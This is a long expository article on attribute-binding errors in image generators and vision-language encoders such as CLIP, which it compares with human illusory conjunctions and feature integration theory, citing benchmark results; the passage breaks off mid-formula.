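# Attribute binding failures and what they show about following compositional specifications

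## What attribute binding is and how requests for several objects go wrong

Attribute binding means assigning each property in a request to the thing it describes. Given the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", image generators, which turn written prompts into pictures, have often produced a blue apple and a red cup, made both objects red, or left out the cup. Colour is the usual example because anyone can check it by eye, but shape and texture raise the same problem. Huang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-CompBench++*, count colour, shape and texture as attribute binding. A generator may also put an accessory on the wrong object, such as the dog's hat on the cat, which Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Token Merging for Training-Free Semantic Binding in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, call a failure of object binding.

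Each thing requested, here the apple and the cup, is an entity. The full request is a compositional specification, a set of requirements on entities, properties, counts and relations that an image must meet in full. The apple-and-cup prompt contains at least four requirements: there must be an apple, there must be a cup, the apple must be red, and the cup must be blue. An image of a red apple beside a white cup meets the first three but not the fourth, so it does not meet the specification.

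How many conditions an image must meet is partly a choice. *TIAM* (Grimal, Le Borgne and colleagues) counts an image as correct if it shows each named object in its colour at least once, whatever else is there. *Lens* (2026), a paper on training image generators, gives stricter rules for rewriting two-colour prompts: exactly one of each object, each colour on its own object only, and no background colours that could confuse the pairing. If the prompt asked for a red apple and a blue cup, an image that also contained a red cup would meet the first standard but not the second.

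A generator is less likely to meet several requirements at once than to meet any one of them. If it met each requirement 95% of the time, independently, it would satisfy a four-part prompt about 81% of the time and a ten-part prompt about 60% of the time. Per-requirement accuracy, the share of single requirements met, can therefore be high while whole-prompt accuracy, the share of prompts with every requirement met, is low. The calculation is simplified because real requirements are not independent. For example, an image with no cup also fails the requirement that the cup be blue.

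*Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2022) reports an early measurement of these failures. People inspected images that Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, had made from prompts like "a red apple and a yellow banana". Both objects appeared in 34.5% of the images, and both had the right colours in 19.2%. Most of the failures were therefore missing objects, since almost two thirds of the images lacked at least one of the two. When both were present, the colours were right a little more than half the time.

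### Kinds of error

| Error | What the image shows for "a red apple and a blue cup" | What tells it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute swap | A blue apple and a red cup | Each colour appears, but only on the other entity |
| Attribute leakage to another entity | A red apple, and a blue cup with red patches | The colour is on its own entity and on another requested one |
| Attribute leakage to the background | A red apple and a blue cup before a red wall | The wall turns green if the prompt asks for a green apple |
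| Omission | An apple and no cup | The entity or property is nowhere in the image |
| Prior override | Nothing visible, as apples are usually red; "a blue apple" may come out red | The usual colour wins even when the prompt names only that entity |

Researchers have published pictures of each of these failures. Grimal and colleagues show Stable Diffusion swapping the colours in "a blue cat and a yellow car" and spreading the red of a bus onto a wall. Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models*, asked for a pink clock and a brown chair and got pink on the chair. Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, show an omission, where a prompt with a blue cat and a bowl produced only the bowl. The stop sign is the standard case of prior override. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, requested a white one from FLUX.1, a newer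 open generator, and it tended to come out red.

Prior override can occur only when the prompt names a property. If someone asks for "a wedding cake" and always gets a tall white one, the generator has used defaults for properties the prompt left unspecified, so it hasn't violated any requirement. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) distinguishes the two cases and uses the term "attribute hallucination" only for unrequested defaults.

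A single image often fits more than one description of what went wrong. According to *TexTailor* (2026), the generator Qwen Image fails on "A blue cloud and a white sky". If it draws a white cloud in a blue sky, it may have swapped the two colours or reverted to the usual ones, and we cannot tell which from the image alone. Some published examples are ambiguous in the same way. Feng and colleagues explain yellow bananas in response to "a yellow apple and red bananas" by the word "yellow" spilling into the representation of "banana". That may well be true, but bananas are usually yellow anyway. Rassin and colleagues describe a prompt for a blue and white dog that produced a black and white one, which they attribute to the usual colours of dogs. But the prompt also mentioned a black door, so the black could have come from there.

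One way to separate the explanations is to prompt for the entity alone. If "a blue cloud" yields a white cloud, the prior is strong enough to cause the error even without the sky in the prompt. The same test can distinguish omission from prior override. A cup must have some colour, so it will probably come out white if the model loses the word "blue". If "a blue cup" works on its own, the longer prompt lost the word; if it fails too, the cause is prior override. Reversing the colours in the prompt also helps, because a prior favours the same picture both times, whereas a swap does not.

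It also helps to compare each drawn entity with every requested one, not only with its own description. Tian, Mao and colleagues (2026) do this in *MultiBind* for images of several people. They measure how closely each generated person resembles each person in a real target photograph, then subtract how much the real people already resembled one another. The results form a grid. For the apple and the cup, the rows would be the two drawn objects and the columns the two requested colours. A correct image would fill one diagonal, and an image with the colours swapped would fill the other. If red leaked onto the cup, both cells in the red column would be filled. If an object's colour matched neither requested colour, its row would be empty.

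Leakage was very common in early Stable Diffusion, perhaps more common than the often-quoted clean swap. Raters working for Rassin and colleagues found 59% of requested properties on the right entity and 69% somewhere they did not belong. These figures add up to 128%, so at least 28% of the properties were in both places. Of the 177 prompts in that set, 144 gave a colour for only one of the two entities, as in "a frog and a brown apple", so there was no second colour to swap.

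The swap is still the error that reveals most about causes. A missing cup might mean that the generator draws cups badly, and a red apple in place of a blue one might mean that blue apples were rare in its training images. Neither explanation works when a request for a red apple and a blue cup produces a blue apple and a red cup. The generator has drawn both objects and both colors, and even managed a blue apple, which is harder to draw than a red one, but it has paired the colors with the wrong objects.

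"A red apple and a blue cup" and "a blue apple and a red cup" contain the same words. A system that kept the words but lost their grouping could not tell the two prompts apart. If it gave one colour to each object, it would still be right half the time by chance. In Feng and colleagues' figures, the colours were right in 56% of the images that contained both objects, which is close to half. This proves little about whether the grouping was lost, because the errors also include leaked and default colours.

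The inference from a swap holds only if the generator can draw each object in its requested colour separately. Grimal and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for single coloured objects from a list of cars, refrigerators, giraffes, elephants and zebras. It drew the object 95% of the time but gave it the right colour in only about 45% of cases, and did worst on the animals. A failure to draw a green giraffe in a two-object prompt is therefore weak evidence about binding, while a failure to draw a blue cup is better evidence.

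### From prompt to picture

Most of the generators in these studies are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. In Stable Diffusion this encoder is the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The vector for "cup" needs to depend on the surrounding words to record that the cup is blue, but this can also mix in attributes of other objects. Hu and colleagues took the prompt "a cat wearing sunglasses and a dog wearing a hat" and gave the generator only the vector for "dog". The generated dogs frequently wore glasses, so in this case the confusion was already in the text vectors before image generation began.

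The model then starts from noise generated from a number called the seed, so the same prompt and seed reproduce the same image. At each step, a network estimates how much of the current picture is noise and subtracts that estimate. Stable Diffusion typically takes 50 steps, and the fast version of FLUX.1 takes four. The early steps determine where objects go. Chefer and colleagues stop intervening halfway through because later steps no longer move the objects.

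The prompt influences the image through cross-attention. For each small region of the emerging image, the model computes a weight for every token in the prompt and mixes the token vectors in those proportions. The region that is turning into a cup should draw mostly on "cup" and "blue". But as Chefer and colleagues point out, no mechanism guarantees that every word will dominate some region, and an entity whose word dominates none does not appear. There is also no guarantee that "blue" will act on the same regions as "cup". When Rassin and colleagues mapped the regions that each word influenced for "a red crown and a golden strawberry", the maps of all the words overlapped at first, regardless of which adjective went with which noun.

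In cross-attention, the image draws on the text vectors, but the text vectors don't change. Newer generators such as FLUX.1 use joint attention, in which text and image positions all draw on one another, so the vector for "cup" can change as the cup takes shape in the image. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, FLUX.1 has 512 text positions and 1,024 image positions.

Grimal and colleagues ran 552 two-object prompts with the same 64 random seeds on six generators and found that some seeds did well across prompts and others did badly. The gap between good and bad seeds within one generator was much larger than the gap between the generators' averages. A single image is therefore poor evidence of a generator's ability, and Grimal and colleagues recommend 32 images per prompt for a stable score.

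Some image generators are autoregressive. They produce an image as a sequence of tokens, each conditioned on those before it, rather than starting from noise. OpenAI (2025) describes image generation in GPT-4o as autoregressive, in contrast to the company's earlier DALL·E. A vision–language model takes images and text as input and answers in text.

### Counting, position and negation

Prompts that test binding often contain other difficulties. "Three red apples to the left of a blue cup, and no spoon" adds a count, a spatial relation and a negation, and an image can get any of these wrong even when every object has the right colour. Spatial relations are the most similar to binding, because swapping "girl" and "horse" in "a girl on the left of a horse" also changes the meaning. Counting concerns how many objects there are, and negation concerns what should be absent, which the prompt has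 to name in order to exclude.

That these are separate abilities shows in how unevenly they have improved. Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *FineGRAIN*, wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 kinds of failure and had people judge the results. These are some of the success rates for the older Stable Diffusion XL and for FLUX.1:

| Kind of prompt | Stable Diffusion XL | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|
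| Colour binding | 40% | 93% |
| Shape binding | 3% | 60% |
| Texture binding | 23% | 43% |
| Spatial relations | 10% | 50% |
| Negation | 46% | 25% |
| Counting | 0% | 0% |

The prompts were meant to provoke failure, so the scores are a poor guide to everyday use, and with at most 30 prompts a row, the smaller differences may be noise. Even so, colour binding went from poor to nearly solved, while counting did not change and negation, if anything, got worse. Mazur and colleagues examined the internals of FLUX.1 and found that different failures had different causes. Given prompts for five objects, it drew 5.3 on average, and its internal representation of "five" blended neighbouring numerals. Given prompts like "a room without a cat", it left out the excluded object in fewer than 9% of images, although the text side of the model did represent its absence.

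The improvement in colour binding suggests that swaps are a local fault of some architectures rather than a general weakness in satisfying joint requirements. Something about the newer generators, whether the encoder, the attention or the training data, removed most of the errors on short prompts. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* likewise advertised a tighter binding of objects to their traits, with 10 to 20 objects in a scene where other systems struggled with five to eight. This is OpenAI's description of its own product, but it does suggest that the limit depends on the design.

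However, similar errors also occur without images. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) found that 13 text-only language models let irrelevant words in a prompt influence what they wrote, so that a man who likes yellow may be described as a school bus driver. This is leakage by association rather than a swap, because the prompt hadn't given the man a different job. People, who have no text encoder, also misassign colours under some conditions. If the fault is local, a better architecture should eliminate swaps, even as the list of requirements grows. If it is general, swaps should return, even in systems with very different architectures, once enough entities with the same kinds of features have to be kept apart at the same time.

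## Illusory conjunctions: how people misbind features

People also see colours on the wrong shapes. Someone who glimpses a green X and a brown T while busy with another task may report a green T. Psychologists call this mistaken combination of features from different objects an illusory conjunction. It resembles an attribute swap, although people often report only half of the swap, such as the green T without the brown X.

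The best-known explanation is feature integration theory, which Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*. According to the theory, people register colours and shapes without effort, but need to focus attention on an object to perceive reliably which colour goes with which shape. Treisman and Gelade stated the theory in an extreme form that they had at first found implausible.

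### How attention joins features

Treisman, in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, describes the process in terms of maps. For a red apple and a blue cup, it would run as follows:

1. The visual system registers features across the whole scene at once, in a separate map for each. The apple activates the map for red and the cup activates the map for blue, while other maps respond to their edges and curves.
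2. Activity in the red map is enough to tell that something is red. It does not tell which shape is red.
3. All the feature maps connect to a master map of locations. When attention selects the apple's location, it retrieves the features present there, such as red and round.
4. Those features form a temporary representation of a single object, which the brain compares with stored descriptions and recognises as an apple.
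5. Attention moves to the cup and the process repeats.

We don't see colourless shapes at the edge of our vision, so features outside the focus of attention must also combine. Treisman and Gelade suggested that knowledge guides how they combine, which is why we are unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky. Where knowledge doesn't help, the combinations may be random.

### Searching for a green T

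If people have to attend to objects one at a time, finding a particular combination of features should take longer as the number of objects grows. Treisman and Gelade tested this by giving six people cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. The non-target letters were always green Xs and brown Ts. In one condition, people looked for a green T, which has the colour of the Xs and the shape of the brown Ts, so only the combination distinguishes it. In the other, they looked for any blue letter or any S, which they could identify by a single feature. A second experiment varied how easy the colours and shapes were to tell apart.

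| Target and other letters | Added time per letter, target present | Added time per letter, target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Blue letter or S, among green Xs and brown Ts | 3 ms | 25 ms |
| Green T, among green Xs and brown Ts | 29 ms | 67 ms |
| Red O, among green Os and red Ns (easy to tell apart) | 21 ms | 40 ms |
| Green T, among green Xs and blue Ts (hard to tell apart) | 55 ms | 92 ms |

Search times for combinations rose linearly with the number of letters, and about half as steeply when the target was present. We would expect this if people checked the letters one at a time and stopped at the target, since on average they would find it halfway through. With only one letter on the card, people took 422 milliseconds to find the green T, no longer than for a blue letter or an S, so the difficulty came from having other objects on the card.

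To check whether the green T was just too similar to everything else on the card, Treisman and Gelade had people look for a medium-sized ellipse among smaller and larger ones. This search was even slower, sometimes taking three seconds, but the times did not rise in a straight line, so a search can be hard without showing the item-by-item pattern.

Researchers soon found that people could search for some combinations quickly, which was a problem for the strict version of the theory, in which a parallel stage for features is followed by a serial stage for combinations. Treisman herself reported very fast searches for combinations of colour and size when the values were easy to tell apart. Jeremy Wolfe's guided search model explains this by letting the first stage direct the second. In a search for a green T, the colour map raises the priority of everything green and the shape map raises the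 priority of every T. The green T gets support from both, so attention goes there early.

Wolfe, Yu and colleagues (1990), in *Limitations on the parallel guidance of visual search*, found that combinations of two colours were much harder to find than combinations of a colour and a shape. That fits the model, because two colours have to share one colour map. Guided search undermines the idea that attention must plod through every object. But it explains how attention finds the right place, and leaves open how the features join once attention is there. (Researchers have since given similar search tasks to vision–language models.)

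### Letters shown for a fifth of a second

Search times are indirect evidence about binding, but Treisman and Schmidt (1982) looked for binding errors directly in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*. In one task, they showed people coloured letters and two digits for about 200 milliseconds. People had to report the digits first, which kept their attention occupied, and then any letters they had seen, with their colours. According to Treisman, people reported illusory conjunctions on about a third of trials, nearly as often as correct combinations. In a similar task with shapes, people were as likely to give a large triangle the blue of a small outlined circle as the blue of another large triangle.

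A report of a green T doesn't prove that anyone saw one. The person may have caught the T and guessed the colour, or mistaken brown for green. Prinzmetal (1981), in *Principles of feature integration in visual perception*, describes how Treisman and Schmidt dealt with this in another experiment. People saw three coloured letters between two digits, reported the digits, and then said whether a given target, such as a red N, had been present. Two kinds of display lacked the target:

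- A conjunction display might hold a green N, a red X and a blue S. Someone could wrongly report a red N by misperceiving the green, or by moving the red from the X to the N.
- A feature display might hold a green N, a brown X and a blue S. There is no red to move, so only misperception or guessing could produce a red N.

People detected the target on 68% of the displays that contained it. They wrongly reported it on 35% of conjunction displays and 22% of feature displays. This 13-point difference is the evidence for illusory conjunctions, but most of the false reports on conjunction displays would probably have occurred without them.

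Later experiments use the same logic to correct for guesses. In *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, Henderson and McClelland (2020) showed people two letters in two of four possible colours and asked about one of them. Someone guessing at random will name the other letter's colour a quarter of the time and one of the two absent colours half the time. So if people name absent colours on 10% of trials, guessing should lead them to name the other letter's colour on about 5%, and only errors above that rate count as illusory conjunctions.

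These corrections assume that misperceptions and guesses are no more likely to produce a displayed colour than an absent one. The psychologist Mieke Donk argued that many supposed illusory conjunctions are misperceived features or guesses.

One of Prinzmetal's own experiments is harder to explain that way. Twelve people looked for a plus sign in two rows of circles, shown for 80 milliseconds on average. Some displays had no plus sign but did have a vertical line in one circle and a horizontal line in another. People reported a plus on 22% of these displays when both lines were in the same row and on 15% when they were in different rows, although the distance between the lines was the same. With two parallel lines, which cannot make a plus, the rates were 7% and 5%. A person who merely noted that both kinds of line were present would have reported a plus equally often in both arrangements.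 Five of the twelve also remarked, unprompted, that they sometimes saw more pluses or lines than they had been told to expect.

Whether inattention causes the errors is less certain. When Treisman and Schmidt removed the digit task, the illusory conjunctions disappeared, but Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, pointed out that the conditions also differed in exposure time, in how soon people reported the shapes, and in whether they knew where to look. Perhaps people saw the colours correctly but forgot which colour went with which shape while reporting the digits. Henderson and McClelland tested this by telling people only after the display which item to report first. When people reported the letter first, they made fewer illusory conjunctions, but some remained, so forgetting cannot explain all of them.

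Henderson and McClelland argue that the literature has mixed up two effects. Most published illusory conjunctions involve closely spaced objects and may be due to crowding, the difficulty of making out an object in peripheral vision when others are near it. They cite an experiment in which people misassigned the colours of tightly packed letters whether the letters appeared for 150 milliseconds or 15 seconds. Illusory conjunctions between distant objects are rarer, and researchers have typically found them only with brief displays and a second task. Several of Henderson and McClelland's own first attempts produced none. These distant cases are real and are better evidence for feature integration theory, but they are harder to produce than textbook accounts suggest.

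### A patient whose colours floated

Friedman-Hill, Robertson and Treisman (1995) studied a man known as R.M., for whom misbinding was an everyday problem. Two strokes had damaged both sides of his posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in locating things. UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together* reports that he could read single letters and name single colours. Shown a red X and a yellow O, he said he saw a yellow X. He made such errors even when he could look at the letters for as long as 10 seconds. He also complained that colours kept shifting or floated off to one side.

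R.M.'s case fits the theory well. If location ties a colour to a shape, someone who has lost track of locations should still detect both but pair them unreliably. He is only one patient, though, and he also had trouble seeing more than one object at a time, so we can't attribute every wrong answer to binding failures alone.

### One code for two scenes

Any system that represents features separately has to solve the problem that R.M.'s brain could not. Suppose a system has one unit each for red, blue, square and circle, and each unit becomes active if its feature is anywhere in the scene. A red square and a blue circle activate all four units. A blue square and a red circle activate the same four. If the code for a scene is the sum of its feature vectors, then

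red + square + blue + circle = blue + square + red + circle

and no later stage can recover the difference from the sum. The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg called this the superposition catastrophe.

Adding a feature for position doesn't prevent misbinding if position is represented by a separate unit. Von der Malsburg's *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function* gives an example from Frank Rosenblatt, an early designer of neural networks. Four neurons respond to a triangle anywhere, a square anywhere, anything in the upper half of the view and anything in the lower half. An output neuron meant to detect a square in the upper half fires when the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active, so it also fires when a triangle is in the upper half and a square is in the lower half.

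Interference is the confusion that arises when a system represents several entities at the same time using the same shared features. It gets worse quickly as entities are added, because every possible pairing of their features produces the same code. Two shapes and two colours can pair up in 2 ways, three of each in 6 ways, and five of each in 120 ways.

### Ways to keep the objects apart

The most direct way to bind features is to have a dedicated unit for every combination, such as one for red squares. For 10 colours and 10 shapes, that takes 100 units, compared with 20 if each colour and shape has its own unit. Adding 10 sizes raises those totals to 1,000 and 30. The system must also have the right unit before it first encounters a combination. Von der Malsburg notes that a brain can't create a new neuron for each new combination, although it can form a new group of active neurons on the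 spot.

Treisman and Gelade found no sign that practice produces dedicated detectors for important combinations of features in two people who searched for green Ts over 1,664 trials. Some neurons do respond to combinations. Many respond to motion together with orientation, for instance, but Treisman found that people were slow to find combinations of those two features.

Another proposal is that the brain binds features through synchronised firing. The neurons for "red" and "square" fire together at one moment, and those for "blue" and "circle" at the next. This needs no extra neurons and works for new combinations. But the groups have to fire in turn, so only a few fit into the fraction of a second in which people react. Von der Malsburg, who favoured the idea, thought the brain might use synchrony only as a stopgap in new situations, and build faster, specialised circuits for combinations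 that recur often.

Binding is also harder when objects share a feature. With a red X and a blue X, the neurons for "X" have to fire in time with those for both colours, which makes it hard to keep the two groups apart. The Association for Psychological Science's *Study Shows Limits on Brain’s Ability to Perceive Multifeatured Objects* describes a test of this by Liat Goldfarb and Treisman. People were faster and more accurate when each colour went with only one shape than when the pairings were mixed. We would expect this result from synchrony, but it is behavioural and doesn't show that neurons were synchronised.

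In feature integration theory, serial attention avoids superposition by handling one object at a time, which took roughly 60 milliseconds per letter in the first search experiment. It requires knowing where things are and having somewhere to keep the first object while attention is on the second. Treisman proposed "object files" for this storage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Mind in a Bind* quotes her description of them as temporary representations that the brain sets up for something at a particular place and time, then updates as it moves or changes.

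Engineers have a similar device in object slots, separate stores that each hold the features of one object. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, compare several kinds. With slots, "red" can appear twice without confusion, and every object has the same format, so the system can compare them. The number of slots is usually fixed, however, and if the slots are identical, something has to stop them all from taking in the same object. Tying each slot to a location solves that but creates a new problem when an object moves. (Some image generators now draw a scene object by object, which applies the same idea to output.)

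Slots are a special case of a more general method, the tensor product. The system multiplies each object's features by a label vector before adding them up:

label 1 ⊗ (red + square) + label 2 ⊗ (blue + circle)

Here ⊗ is the outer product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a grid. Swapping the colours now changes the sum. If the labels are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the system can recover each object exactly. However, the representation is larger, and reading anything out of it takes an extra step.

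### From seeing a scene to generating one

Greff and colleagues divide the binding problem into three parts. Segregation is splitting the input into objects, representation is keeping each object's features separate from those of other objects, and composition is using the objects to draw inferences or build something new. Superposition is a problem of representation. Prinzmetal's plus signs also involve segregation, because which lines people joined depended on how they grouped the circles.

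A viewer has to work out from light and edges that there are two objects, whereas an image generator is given them in the prompt. The phrase "a red apple and a blue cup" names both objects, and its grammar assigns each a colour. The generator has to preserve that grouping and then compose a picture, placing the apple and the cup in positions the prompt doesn't specify.

Most of the human errors came from displays that disappeared within a fifth of a second, usually while people were doing another task. The exceptions, crowded letters and R.M., involve poor information about location. A generator has the whole prompt available at every step, so if it swaps two colours, the reason can't be a lack of time to read the prompt.

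The word "attention" also means different things in the two fields. In Treisman's theory, attention binds features by excluding everything outside one location, whereas cross-attention lets every region of an image draw on all the words at once. So the experiments on people don't show that generators misbind for the same reason. Superposition could still occur in a generator if its text encoder blended the features of the apple and the cup. Researchers can test for that by checking whether the encoder gives usefully different vectors to a caption and to the same caption with its colours swapped.

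## CLIP and captions with the colours swapped

CLIP is the natural encoder to test first because Stable Diffusion's text encoder came from it. CLIP has two separate networks, one for images and one for captions, and each turns its input into a single vector of length 1. The similarity of an image and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which equals the dot product because both vectors have length 1. OpenAI trained the two networks together on 400 million captioned images.

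### What the training rewards

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, describe the training and argue that it gives CLIP little reason to learn binding. For each batch of N images and their N captions, CLIP computes all N × N similarities. The loss for image j is

−log( exp(S_jj / τ) / Σ_k exp(S_jk / τ) )

where S_jk is the similarity of image j and caption k, and τ is a scaling factor. The loss is small when the image's own caption scores well above the others. A second loss does the same for each caption across the images. Training therefore pulls matched pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart.

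CLIP's training batches held 32,768 image-caption pairs, so a photo of a red apple and a blue cup had to match its own caption better than 32,767 others. Nearly all of those would describe other things, such as dogs, beaches or cars, and an encoder can rule them out by representing only that the photo contains an apple and a cup. It would need to represent which colour goes with which object only if the batch also contained a caption like "a blue apple and a red cup", which rarely happens.

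Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested how much word order matters by scrambling the words in the captions of COCO and Flickr30k, two standard collections of captioned photos. Most of the models they tested still matched images to captions almost as well as before, which explains why the usual evaluations hadn't exposed the problem.

### A caption as the sum of its words

Suppose the text encoder simply added up one vector per word. Then

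v(red apple, blue cup) = red + apple + blue + cup = blue + apple + red + cup = v(blue apple, red cup)

This is the same superposition problem, in a caption. The image vector u has the same dot product with both caption vectors, so even a perfect image encoder couldn't make the correct caption score higher.

CLIP's real text encoder takes account of word order, so the two captions get at least slightly different vectors. We can write them as m + d and m − d, where m is their midpoint and d is half the difference between them. If u is the image vector, the image's scores for the two captions differ by 2u · d. CLIP reliably picks the right caption only if u · d is positive when the first caption is correct and negative when the second is.

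That can go wrong in two ways. If d is close to zero, the text encoder has lost the pairing. Or d could be large, but the image encoder records the pairing in some other direction, so u · d doesn't help identify the right caption. A test in which CLIP only chooses between captions can't distinguish these cases.

### Tests with rearranged captions

The best-known early test is by Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*. Four experts put together 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" and its reverse. They scored models in three ways:

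| Score | What the model must get right | Chance | CLIP | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The caption for each of the two images | 25% | 30.75% | 89.5% |
| Image | The image for each of the two captions | 25% | 10.5% | 88.5% |
| Group | All of the above | 16.7% | 8% | 85.5% |

CLIP's image score is well below chance, as we would expect if it gave the two captions nearly the same vector. The image closer to one caption would then also be closer to the other, so CLIP would pick the same image twice and fail the example. Random guessing would pick different images half the time.

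Winoground tests more than binding, though. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found that 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual wording. CLIP's score also depends heavily on the kind of swap. It got a text score of 81% on a small group of examples like "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", where the words themselves change form. On captions that make two statements, like "left is blue and right is red", which are the closest to the apple and the cup, its text score was 18.5% and its group score was 1.9%.

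Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a larger test from real photos, with 28,748 cases that swap attributes between two objects. For a photo of a crouched cat beside an open door, the wrong caption is "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. In another test, CLIP had to pick the original caption over four rearrangements of it, so chance was 20%. For example, "Remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair" could be rearranged as "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene". CLIP scored 46% on COCO captions and 59% on Flickr30k captions. These scores show some sensitivity to word order, but CLIP still preferred a scrambled caption about half the time.

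Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, review the objection that a model can solve some of these benchmarks by comparing the captions and ignoring the image. For example, anyone can reject "the open cat and the crouched door" without seeing the photo. SugarCrepe, a later benchmark with more sensible wrong captions, reduces the problem, but its correct captions are still more likely than the wrong ones to resemble training text. Winoground is safer because each caption is right for one of the two images, so a model gains nothing by always preferring the same one.

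CLIP did badly even with the extra clue, but the objection does cast doubt on some of the reported improvements. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further with captions whose words they had swapped and with images that closely resembled one another. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 71% on attributes, up from CLIP's 62%, and 86% on COCO word order, up from 46%. But *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested both models on rendered coloured shapes, where no pairing is more plausible than another, and NegCLIP got 21.8% and CLIP 22.2%, both below the chance level of 25%. Part of NegCLIP's gain may have come from learning to spot odd captions, although it may also have done badly on the shapes because they look nothing like the photos it trained on.

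Martha Lewis and colleagues had earlier used rendered shapes for the same reason in their concept-binding test, which Pearson and colleagues extended. Each image shows two objects that differ in colour and shape, such as a yellow cube and a cyan cone. The model chooses among five labels: the correct "yellow cube", the swapped labels "yellow cone" and "cyan cube", and two others. Random guessing would score 20%. A model that detected only which colours and shapes were present could often rule out the last two labels and guess among the other three, scoring about 33%. CLIP scored between 22% and 35% on the four sets of images.

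CLIP had no such trouble recognising the colours and shapes themselves. When it was shown one object and had to choose from all 32 combinations of colour and shape, it was right 68% to 87% of the time. When it was shown two objects and had to choose from three labels, none of them swapped, it was right 70% to 93% of the time.

Pearson and colleagues then trained CLIP further on some of the combinations. Its score rose to 76–79% on those, but was only 23% on the main test set of new combinations. ViLT, which processes the image and text together in one network, reached 83% on the same test set after further training. CLIP seems to have difficulty partly because it keeps its image and text encoders separate until the final comparison, though ViLT differs from it in other ways too.

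### Lost or misaligned?

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested CLIP's image and text encoders separately, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that compute weighted sums of a vector's entries. For each shape, a probe used CLIP's vector to predict which of eight colours that shape had, in combinations that weren't in the probe's training data. On rendered scenes with two objects, the probes were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for captions, where chance is 12%. CLIP itself was right 56% of the time when it had to choose between the correct caption and the one with the colours swapped for such scenes.

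Another test was a version of Treisman's search for a combination of features. The probe had to detect whether an image of green spheres and red cubes also contained a red sphere. It was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while matching the image directly to captions performed at chance.

High probe scores can mislead, because a probe may extract pairings that the encoder never learned to represent. To check for this, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders only to detect which colours were present, without linking them to shapes. Probes on these encoders still scored 66% for images and 85% for captions. The 100% for CLIP's captions is therefore less impressive than it looks beside 12%, but CLIP still clearly outscored these encoders.

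A repair they call LABCLIP is stronger evidence. It leaves CLIP unchanged and multiplies each caption vector by one matrix, which they trained using captions with swapped attributes. On new test images, accuracy at choosing between the right and the swapped caption rose from 58% to 95% for rendered shapes, and from 50% to 94% for rendered animals. On the real photos in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' attribute test, it rose only from 63% to 69%. No matrix could have separated two captions with the same vector, so d was not zero. The image and text encoders encoded the pairing in different directions.

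Kang and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion that same year, by a geometric argument. They asked where an ideal encoder would have to place its vectors:

1. The vector for an image of two objects should be close to the vector for each and far from those for all other objects. The best place for it is the sum of the two objects' vectors, rescaled to length 1.
2. A red car is still more like a black car than like a ball, so colour should move an object's vector only a little. They write the vector for a red car as (1 − δ) car + p red, where δ is small and p is the amount of "red" added.
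3. If red is equally typical of cars and balls, p is the same for both. The same holds for black, with an amount q.
4. A red car and a black ball therefore add up to (1 − δ)(car + ball) + p red + q black. So do a black car and a red ball.

The conclusion follows, but it depends on step 2, which assumes that "red" moves every object's vector in the same direction. Kang and colleagues show that the result survives random departures from this rule. But an encoder could depart from it systematically by adding something that depends on the colour and the object together, and a vector of length 1 can represent that. The argument therefore establishes that an encoder which adds up colours and objects can't bind them, but not that every encoder with one vector per image must work that way. Kang and colleagues also argued that reprojecting CLIP's vectors would not help, which is hard to reconcile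 with LABCLIP.

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) measured how closely CLIP's vectors match the sum of separate vectors for colours and shapes. These sums accounted for up to 84% of the variation in caption vectors and 71% in image vectors. When they subtracted the sums and ran probes on the remainder, the probes could hardly identify any single colour or shape, but still identified whole objects 99% of the time for captions and 85% for images. Kang and colleagues' account of CLIP is therefore mostly right, but it leaves out the part of the vectors that encodes which colour goes with which shape.

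That remainder seems to follow no simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from a list of the colours and shapes in a scene. For combinations the networks hadn't seen, the predicted image vectors identified the objects correctly less than 20% of the time. If CLIP's image and text encoders each treat every combination as a special case, and do so differently, we shouldn't expect them to agree. This could plausibly explain the misalignment, though the experiment doesn't prove it.

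Uselis and colleagues then trained pairs of encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes with up to two objects. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them in training before they could reliably recognise the rest. With 125,000 possible objects, seeing 40% was enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the others. Simple sums couldn't reproduce this, but formulas with a product could. In its simplest form,

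v(red apple) = red + apple + red′ ⊙ apple′

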